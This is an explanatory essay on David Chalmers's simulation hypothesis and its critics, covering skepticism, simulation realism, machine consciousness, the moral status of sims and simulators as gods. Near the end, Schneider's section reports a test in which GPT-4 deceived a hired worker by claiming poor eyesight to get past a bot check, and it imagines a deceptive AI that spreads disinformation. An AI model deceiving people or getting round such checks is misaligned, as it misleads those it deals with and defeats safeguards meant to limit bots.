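Chalmers first argues, without using any of these numbers, that we cannot know we're not in a simulation. A perfect simulation would be indistinguishable from the world it simulates, so any proof someone offers that they aren't in one could itself be simulated. In his example, someone points to their wonderful kitten and says that nobody could simulate that, but there could be simulated kittens too. We might get evidence that we are in a simulation, for example if the simulators showed us the source code, but no evidence could fully prove that we aren't.

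Many philosophers think we can know things without being able to prove them in this sense. The *Online Appendices for Reality+* report a 2020 survey in which 22 percent favored the reply that an ordinary external world is the best explanation of our experience. Another 19 percent favored externalism, the view that a person can know something because their belief is in fact reliable, or rests on evidence in their surroundings, even if they can't show this. Another 11 percent favored contextualism, the view that "know" has a stricter meaning in philosophical discussions than in ordinary ones.

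The probability that we are in a simulation affects whether we can know that we aren't. If I think there is a one-in-four chance that my train isn't running, I don't know that it is running, even by everyday standards. According to Chalmers, the simulation argument makes the simulation hypothesis a serious possibility, and the usual answers to skepticism are then too weak to rule it out. He doesn't need a probability of 25 percent for this, and in his summary of the book he speaks only of a "non-negligible" one. It is unclear how low the probability could be and still support his conclusion. People often claim to know things that have a 1 percent chance of being false, so the conclusion that we can't know is debatable at Schwitzgebel's figures and looks weak at Godfrey-Smith's.

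### The cube and the zebras

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has argued that we can know we are not in a simulation by looking around. Seeing a cube, as opposed to seeming to see one, requires that a cube be there. If I see a cube, then on his view my seeing it is evidence that lets me know this is a cube. Peacocke also rejects simulation realism, and thinks philosophical reflection can show that if this is a cube, we are not in a simulation. He concludes that I can know we are not in one. A sim with exactly the same experiences could not know this, because it doesn't see a cube and so lacks my evidence.

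In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a 2024 reply to Peacocke and two other commentators, Chalmers answers with an example about zoos. Suppose I have learned that 90 percent of the "zebras" in zoos are holograms that I can't tell from real zebras, and I happen to be looking at a real one. Even if the real zebra is part of my evidence, I can't know that it isn't a hologram, and I should be 90 percent confident that it is one. The same holds if I learn that in nine out of ten countries every zoo zebra is a hologram, and I have no sign that my country is special. Chalmers then replaces countries with worlds and zebras with tables. If I know that in nine out of ten worlds all the apparent tables are simulated, I should be 90 percent confident that my table is simulated.

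Most externalists can accept this, since they agree that other information can defeat the evidence of the senses. Chalmers knows of one externalist, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who takes what she calls the "radical option". On her view, a person might still know that the animal is a zebra, even though believing it would be unreasonable. If the same holds for simulations, some nonsims could know that they are nonsims, but it would still be unreasonable for them to believe it.

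The zoo example is convincing because in it I know that holograms are common. Nobody knows that sims are common, and Chalmers puts the chance that they are at only about 25 percent. A closer comparison would be a zoo with a one-in-four chance that nearly all the zebras are holograms. I still wouldn't know that I was looking at a zebra, so the reply works for someone who accepts his estimate, but it does little to persuade someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand. Chalmers concedes that the simulation argument plays a "crucial role" here, and that his initial case, the only one Peacocke was addressing, did not use it.

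Peacocke could also reason in the opposite direction: I know that this is a cube, so I am not a sim, so there are probably not many sims. This would be foolish in the zoo, where I have independent information about the holograms. But our information about sims is speculation about civilizations nobody has observed, and it isn't obvious that this should outweigh what I see. Thomas, who is himself an externalist about evidence, tries to show that facts about how the world appears could prevent such knowledge even if nobody knows that sims are common. He calls the position defensible but admits he has no compelling argument for it.

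### Why global skepticism does not follow

Suppose Chalmers is right that we can't know. A skeptic will add that if we can't know we're not in a simulation, we can't know anything about the external world. Chalmers rejects this added premise, and his reason is simulation realism. He argues for it with an example from physics:

1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
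3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

The photon role is what photons do according to physics, such as how they travel and affect other things. In a simulation, some pattern of bits does all of this, so photons exist there and are made of bits. Chalmers thinks the same goes for physical theories in general, because they describe only the world's structure, meaning its mathematical pattern and what causes what. A faithful simulation has the same structure as the universe it simulates, so a theory that is true of one is true of the other.

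Terry Horgan denies that role and structure are enough. He holds that experience acquaints us directly with properties such as distance and shape, and that we believe the things around us have these properties. A brain in a vat has the same experiences and makes the same judgments, but nothing around it has those properties, so most of its beliefs are false.

Chalmers grants that we experience things as having simple, primitive colors and as sitting in a single absolute space, as might have been the case in the Garden of Eden. Things in a simulation would lack these features, but according to physics, so do things in the ordinary world. Under relativity there is no absolute space, yet it is still true that the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall. Our everyday beliefs can therefore be true even though the world isn't quite as we experience it, and Chalmers sees no reason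 why the same couldn't hold in a simulation. Horgan accepts an account like this for color, but not for space.

Peacocke argues against the same idea using an example about sound. He imagines a world with two dimensions of space, where a sound affects only other sounds that are close to it in pitch. Pitch then does part of what a third dimension would do, but he argues that it still isn't space. Chalmers replies that this changes if pitch also causes our experiences of depth. If we discovered that our own third dimension had always been pitch, he thinks we would say we had found out what space was made of. He is less sure about a case in which pitch affects how things move and interact but not how we perceive them.

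In a 2022 review of Reality+, Yuval Avnur questioned what simulation realism achieves even if it is true. A skeptic could invent the word "tabby" for anything that plays the causal role of a table, and then claim to know that there are tabbies. The skeptic doesn't know whether there is a table, because it might be part of a simulation, while Chalmers says he doesn't know whether the table is part of a simulation. Avnur thinks both are ignorant of the same thing, namely what is causing their experience of a table.

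Avnur is right that the same possibilities remain open. But people knew that there were tables long before they knew what matter was made of. If Chalmers is right about what tables are, we can likewise know that they exist without knowing whether they are digital. Avnur's objection is stronger when the possibilities differ in more than what things are made of, as with simulations that leave out most of what we believe exists.

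### Small simulations

Simulation realism protects only our beliefs about things the simulation contains. Schwitzgebel asks how confident we can be that, if we are sims, our simulation includes billions of people and a long past. It might contain a single city, with fake news from outside and false memories for anyone who returns from a trip. It might have begun ten years ago, or it might contain only me and my room and last only ten minutes. In such cases, much of what I believe would be false.

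In the book, Chalmers answers that large simulations are simpler, because the simulators can set up a few laws of nature and let everything else follow. Schwitzgebel finds this inconclusive, since a large simulation also contains many more objects and people and would probably require more resources. Our own simulations also give some reason to doubt Chalmers's answer. We run many small scenarios as games and scientific projects, whereas our planet-scale climate models treat people only in aggregate.

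Chalmers replied in 2024 that a simulation of one city would be hard to keep small. Suppose he is in New York and remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California. The simulators would have had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation, and anything much cruder than a full simulation of him would be easy to detect. The simulated Schwitzgebel will mention other people, some of whom will also appear on calls, and soon the simulators will have to simulate billions of people. Chalmers accepts that they might keep the simulation smaller by editing New Yorkers' memories, but he sets this aside as a problem about mind control, which could arise without any simulation.

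That leaves mainly large simulations, which cover most of the Earth, and tiny ones, such as one person thinking in a room for a few minutes. Tiny simulations would take far fewer resources, so there might be a million of them for every large one. But if each tiny simulation holds one person and each large one holds a billion, large simulations still hold a thousand times as many people. Schwitzgebel, who had anticipated this argument, answers that the difference in resources might still favor small simulations. Chalmers says he has already allowed for that difference by assuming a ratio of a million to one. His conclusion depends heavily on that ratio, because at a billion to one the two kinds would hold equal numbers of people.

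Chalmers allows a probability of at least one in ten that our simulation is small, if we are in one, because he doesn't trust the calculation enough to settle for one in a thousand. Combined with the book's 25 percent chance that we are in a simulation, this gives at least a 2.5 percent chance that we are in a small one, which is more than the 1 percent he told Godfrey-Smith was worth taking seriously. If a chance of that size can stop me from knowing that I'm not in a simulation, it should also stop me from knowing that the distant friends I remember exist. Chalmers says he has not refuted these more limited doubts. He denies only that they extend to everything, since many everyday beliefs would be true even in a small simulation.

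## Simulated minds as real minds, and simulators as gods

Anyone who wonders whether they are a sim knows that they are conscious. If no program could be conscious, they could rule out being a pure sim, however many pure sims there were. They might still be a biosim, but there are unlikely to be enough biosims to support the simulation argument, so the argument requires that programs can be conscious.

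Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a program would be conscious if it reproduced a brain's computations in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses. He doesn't assume that a program must be conscious if it behaves like a person. Chalmers offers an argument that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

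The argument is a thought experiment:

1. Take a conscious person and replace one neuron with a silicon chip that does the same job, so that it sends the same signals whenever it receives the same signals.
2. The neighboring neurons can't tell the difference. The rest of the brain carries on as before, and so does the person.
3. Repeat this until every neuron is a chip.
4. Along the way, the person's consciousness must fade gradually, vanish at some point, or stay.

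If consciousness fades as chips replace the neurons, then halfway through, the person has only dim experiences but still says that colors look as bright as ever, because the chips produce the same speech as the neurons would have. The person is perfectly rational but badly wrong about their own experience. If consciousness vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron takes the person from a full mental life to none. Chalmers finds it most plausible that consciousness stays. The silicon brain at the end is then conscious, and because he regards it as akin to a simulation of the original, he concludes that a simulated brain can be conscious too.

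The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch would more readily accept that a silicon brain is conscious than that a program is. They hold that no conventional computer could be conscious, because everything it does passes through a central processor. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Chalmers replies that 84 billion simulated neurons would still be interacting, and he doesn't see why it should matter that a processor handles the interactions. If it does matter, simulators could use parallel hardware instead. He also says that nobody understands consciousness and that he could be wrong. If people ever start moving their minds onto computers, he would keep some people biological in case the uploaded ones have no experiences.

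### The case for living neurons

Godfrey-Smith doubts the second step. A chip is physically different from a neuron, so it will work slightly differently, and the person's behavior will change by a millisecond here or a millimeter there. He sees no reason to think that these changes will stay small, or that experience will stay the same as they add up.

Godfrey-Smith also agrees with the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, who thinks that two kinds of brain activity matter to experience and affect each other. The first is the discrete spikes that neurons fire, which pass from cell to cell and are what computational models usually copy. The second is large-scale electrical oscillations, which doctors can record with electrodes on the scalp. These come from ions moving across cell membranes, too weakly to set off a spike. The oscillations influence exactly when a neuron fires, and the timing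 determines which group of neurons it is acting with.

A program could represent these oscillations by storing numbers in memory and updating them quickly, but Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious system needs a physical version of the process itself. He admits that he can't show this. He aims to show that the usual arguments give us no positive reason to think that minds can run on any suitable hardware.

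Chalmers answers the point about timing by appealing to noise in the brain. Random variation could easily have made any neuron fire a tiny fraction of a second later, and the person would still have behaved reasonably. So the chips need to match neurons only to within that variation. The person's behavior doesn't have to stay exactly the same either, as long as it remains humanlike and they don't start reporting that their experiences are fading.

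Chalmers replies to the point about oscillations that a running computer does more than represent a brain. Its parts really affect one another, and at some level of abstraction they do so in the same pattern as the neurons. The disagreement is then about which level matters. Chalmers favors functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on the pattern of causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. A biological view like Godfrey-Smith's holds that consciousness also depends on the physical processes that carry the pattern.

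The reply about noise seems right, but the replacement argument helps less with the oscillations. If the chips reproduce only the spikes, the oscillations will stop, and on van Swinderen's account the spikes will soon change too. If the chips also produce electrical oscillations, the person may well stay conscious, but the finished brain will then contain the process that Godfrey-Smith says a program lacks. Chalmers would still need a separate reason to think that a program without that process would be conscious. He thinks surgeons may replace neurons in the coming decades, which would provide some evidence, though more directly about silicon brains than about programs. Meanwhile, he accepts that biological views are serious possibilities.

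### An objection from panpsychism

In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) raise a related doubt, starting from two theories that Chalmers has explored. According to panpsychism, consciousness or some precursor of it is a fundamental property of the physical world, like mass or charge. According to panqualityism, qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world, and conscious beings experience them.

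If either theory is true, a brain may have to combine these properties physically in the right way to produce coherent experience. A digital computer might only calculate with descriptions of them. A digital model of a mercury thermometer, for example, uses numbers to represent the mercury's expansion, but no mercury expands. Summers and Arvan point to evidence that brains, too, are partly analog. The size of a neuron's spike can make a difference, for instance, and neurons can affect one another at a distance through electromagnetic fields. Digital sims might therefore have no experiences, or only incoherent ones.

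Simulators could try analog computers, but existing ones control only a few quantities, such as voltage and frequency. Summers and Arvan suspect that a machine that controlled everything relevant would simply be a brain. That would leave only brains in vats. They doubt that an advanced civilization would produce many with lives like ours, since people who could experience being a wizard or a rock star would rarely choose an ordinary life with its boredom and bereavements. In that case, they conclude, the probability that we live in a simulation is immeasurably small.

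Neither theory implies by itself that sims lack experience. Computers consist of the same fundamental matter as brains, so if matter has these properties, computers have them too. Whether a digital computer combines them in the right way is an open question, and Summers and Arvan say only that it may not. They don't claim that either theory is true. Their argument is a reason to doubt that conscious sims are possible, but Chalmers's estimate already allows for considerable doubt about that.

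### What simulators would owe to sims

If sims can be conscious, it matters how simulators treat them. Chalmers thinks a being's moral status depends mainly on whether it is conscious. Moral status may come in degrees, so that a fish counts for something but for less than a human. A sim with a simulated human brain would have the same kinds of conscious states as we do, and would matter just as much. In *Reality+* he concludes that it would not be acceptable to kill five sims to save one human. He told Nautilus that to say otherwise would be "a kind of bio-chauvinism".

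In the same interview, Chalmers compared the moral status of an unconscious being to that of a rock. He was less sure when the Future of Life Institute asked him about sophisticated zombies, which is what philosophers call beings that behave like us but have no consciousness. He said that intelligence or planning might carry some moral weight of its own, but that if he had to kill either a zombie or an equivalent conscious being, he would kill the zombie.

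The moral status of sims gives simulators a reason not to create them. Bostrom considered whether advanced civilizations might all decide that ancestor simulations are wrong because of the suffering in them. He didn't find it obvious that they are wrong, since we tend to think the existence of the human race is very good.

The philosopher Grace Helton has pointed out that simulators could instead fill a world with mindless people, either to avoid causing suffering or to save computing power, and include only one person with a mind. If there are many such "solipsistic" simulations, each of us should take seriously the possibility of being the one person with a mind. Simulation realism doesn't show that the other people have minds too. It may show that there are tables in a simulation, because anything that plays the role of a table is one, but Chalmers denies that consciousness is just a matter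 of playing a role.

Chalmers replies with the same arithmetic he uses against tiny simulations. One ordinary simulation with a billion conscious people has a thousand times as many conscious people as a million solipsistic simulations, each with one conscious person and nearly a billion zombies. A conscious sim should therefore expect that other people in its simulation are conscious too.

Only a ratio of more than a billion to one would reverse this. Simulators trying to save computing power are unlikely to produce such a ratio unless zombies take very little computing power to simulate, because each solipsistic world still has to contain so many of them. Widespread moral scruples among simulators might produce it, but the most scrupulous would leave out the last conscious person as well, and we know our world has at least one.

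Chalmers thinks the laws of nature don't allow zombies that are physically or functionally identical to conscious people, but he isn't certain. He also can't rule out cruder zombies that only behave like us, perhaps descendants of today's language models. He is open to the idea that many simulations are solipsistic, and he agrees that being in one would be very bad.

Chalmers disagrees with Helton about what would make a solipsistic world bad. She emphasizes that a person in such a world would lack knowledge of other people. He imagines someone whose friends do have minds, but who believes this without good reason. That person's life seems only slightly worse than ours, so he thinks the existence of other minds matters more than knowledge of them. He accepts that if simulated worlds are more likely than unsimulated ones to be solipsistic, we may each have some reason to hope we are not in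 a simulation.

### How a simulator compares with God

The title of the seventh chapter of *Reality+* asks whether God is a hacker in the next universe up. Chalmers compares a simulator with the God of traditional theism on four points:

| | Traditional God | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Created everything | Created our universe, but not all of reality |
| Power | All-powerful | Very powerful, and perhaps all-powerful, within our universe |
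| Knowledge | All-knowing | Perhaps able to know everything that happens in our universe |
| Goodness | Perfectly good and wise | Not necessarily good or wise |

Chalmers says that our simulator might be a teenage hacker. He also likens a simulator to a demiurge, a lesser god who made this world but is not in charge of the whole, because a simulator creates only part of reality. It could be an ordinary inhabitant of its own universe. Chalmers has always thought of himself as an atheist, but he told the New Statesman (2022) that the simulation idea shows one way there could be a creator who doesn't seem especially supernatural. Life after death also seems to him a more open possibility than it once did, because simulators might copy a person's code into another world when the person dies.

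Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone simulating our world would deserve to be called a god. The simulator would exist outside our space and might be able to pause our world without our noticing, or return it to an earlier point and change something. He argues that if Zeus counts as a god, so does our simulator, even if it is an unimpressive teenager in its own world. On this view, whether a being is a god depends on its relation to a particular world.

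Bostrom had made a similar comparison in 2003. He called simulators "omnipotent" in the sense that they can interfere in our world even in ways that break its physical laws, and "omniscient" in the sense that they can monitor everything in it. But he added that simulators may be simulated themselves, and so could be punished by more powerful gods. Only those in the unsimulated world have no simulators above them. A simulator who can't rule out being simulated might therefore treat us well out of self-interest, but only if it had some reason to think its own simulators cared how it behaved.

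### Design and worship

Many religious people argue for God from signs of design in the world. A modern version starts from the constants of physics. If their values had been slightly different, life could not have existed, and some people take this fine-tuning as evidence that someone chose them. Chalmers thinks such arguments support a simulator at least as well as God, because a simulator could also have chosen the constants, and a designer need not be supernatural or perfect. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi similarly argues that the simulation hypothesis undermines the inference from a designer of the universe to a supernatural being of immense power and knowledge. *Simulations all the way up!*, a paper in the journal Analytic Philosophy, argues that fine-tuning should make an atheist who is impressed by it more confident that we are in a simulation, not that God exists.

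The obvious difficulty is that the simulator needs an explanation too. It presumably lives in a universe that can support intelligent life, and we can ask why that universe has suitable laws. If the answer is another simulator, the same question arises one level up. Chalmers is inclined to think there has to be an unsimulated reality somewhere, though he allows that the levels might go on forever. A believer can say that God needs no further explanation because God exists necessarily, but that is a different argument, and it doesn't show that the designer of our universe was God.

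Chalmers's wording varies on whether a simulator would be a god. At one point he says that if we are in a simulation, its creator is our God. Later he denies that even an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good simulator would be a god "in the genuine sense", because a genuine god must be worthy of worship. He adds, "I do not think any being is worthy of worship." If the God of the Bible exists, Chalmers would respect and admire him, and might be in awe of him, but wouldn't feel bound to worship him.

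A Christian critic, in Information Insights' *An Australian philosopher's fascinating argument against God*, objects that Chalmers gives no argument for this. If a being can deserve unlimited respect, admiration and awe, it is unclear what more it would need in order to deserve worship. The objection is fair, given how sweeping the claim is. But the critic also treats the claim as Chalmers's reason for thinking a simulator more likely than God, and it doesn't support that conclusion, because whether a being deserves worship has no bearing on whether it designed the universe.

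The claim is easier to accept for a simulator, because being able to run a program doesn't make anyone good. Chalmers sees no reason to base a religion or our ethics on our simulator. He thinks ethics and meaning come from our own consciousness and our dealings with one another, whoever created us.

### If the simulator is cruel

Schwitzgebel thinks we can learn something about the simulator's character from what it made. The world contains a great deal of suffering that seems to serve no purpose, from tooth decay to the Holocaust. Either the simulator can't prevent this suffering or it prefers not to. If it can't, it made billions of people capable of suffering and kept no means of helping them, such as the ability to give Hitler a heart attack. But a being that can create a world can probably also adjust it. If the simulator can prevent the suffering but prefers not to, it may be a scientist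 who regards us as laboratory animals, or an artist who thinks the work requires our pain.

Theologians have long defended God, for example by arguing that this is the best of all possible worlds. Following David Hume, Schwitzgebel answers that such a defense may be reasonable for someone who already knows that a perfectly good God exists. But nobody has independent grounds for thinking a simulator is good, and nobody would guess it just from looking at the world.

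He concludes that we should hope we are not in a simulation, arguing that the world is morally worse if someone chose its suffering than if the suffering comes from natural forces. Similarly, a child's death through murder or neglect is worse than one in an unforeseeable accident.

Chalmers replies that any creator raises this problem. The usual defenses of God are about as convincing for a simulator, so Schwitzgebel should hope that there is no creator at all. Chalmers suspects that if we have a creator, it is "at best morally imperfect", but he isn't sure that this would make things worse for us, since we already know how much suffering there is. A creator might give us more reason both to fear that the world will suddenly end and to hope for an afterlife.

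Schwitzgebel can accept most of this. Chalmers himself holds that the simulation hypothesis includes the claim that someone created our world, so any reason to hope we have no creator is also a reason to hope we are not in a simulation. Schwitzgebel's conclusion is about whether the world would be morally worse, which is a separate question from whether knowing about a bad creator would be worse for us.

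### If the simulator is a deceiver

The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora who builds a simulation to deceive its inhabitants. Pandora gives it laws very different from those of her own universe, a fake history and an invented religion, and fills its internet with programs that spread disinformation.

Schneider has two reasons for thinking a simulator would be an AI. Other civilizations, if there are any, may be billions of years older than ours, and she expects the most advanced to consist of AIs. She also thinks simulating our universe would take a superintelligent quantum computer. We can't assume that such a system would share our values or be honest. She mentions a test in which the language model GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker it was a human with poor eyesight.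 Schneider allows that the chance that we are in a deceptive simulation may be below 10 percent, but she considers the possibility too serious to dismiss.

Chalmers finds it quite plausible that our simulator would be an AI. He replies that a simulator can intend to deceive people without succeeding. The machines in *The Matrix* may have meant to give people the illusion that there are tables, but if simulation realism is correct, the people were right about the tables and the machines had made a philosophical mistake. Pandora needn't be deceiving anyone by inventing laws either, because they are the real laws of the world that its inhabitants live in and form beliefs about. The inhabitants would be wrong only if they assumed the same laws held in Pandora's universe.

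He accepts that Pandora could deceive people about many particular matters, as people in our world already deceive one another. He hopes that an AI able to simulate a universe would have overcome the biases of present systems, but he grants that the bias and misinformation around us support Schneider's view.

The fake history is harder to explain away. If Pandora started her world last week, with records and memories already in place, then most of what its inhabitants believe about the past is false, whatever their tables are made of. In the book, Chalmers argues that the obvious way to produce a convincing fossil record is to simulate the past in detail, in which case the past really happened. That is a good reason to expect a real past if the simulator wants to save effort, but one who wants to deceive us might be willing to do the extra work of faking it.
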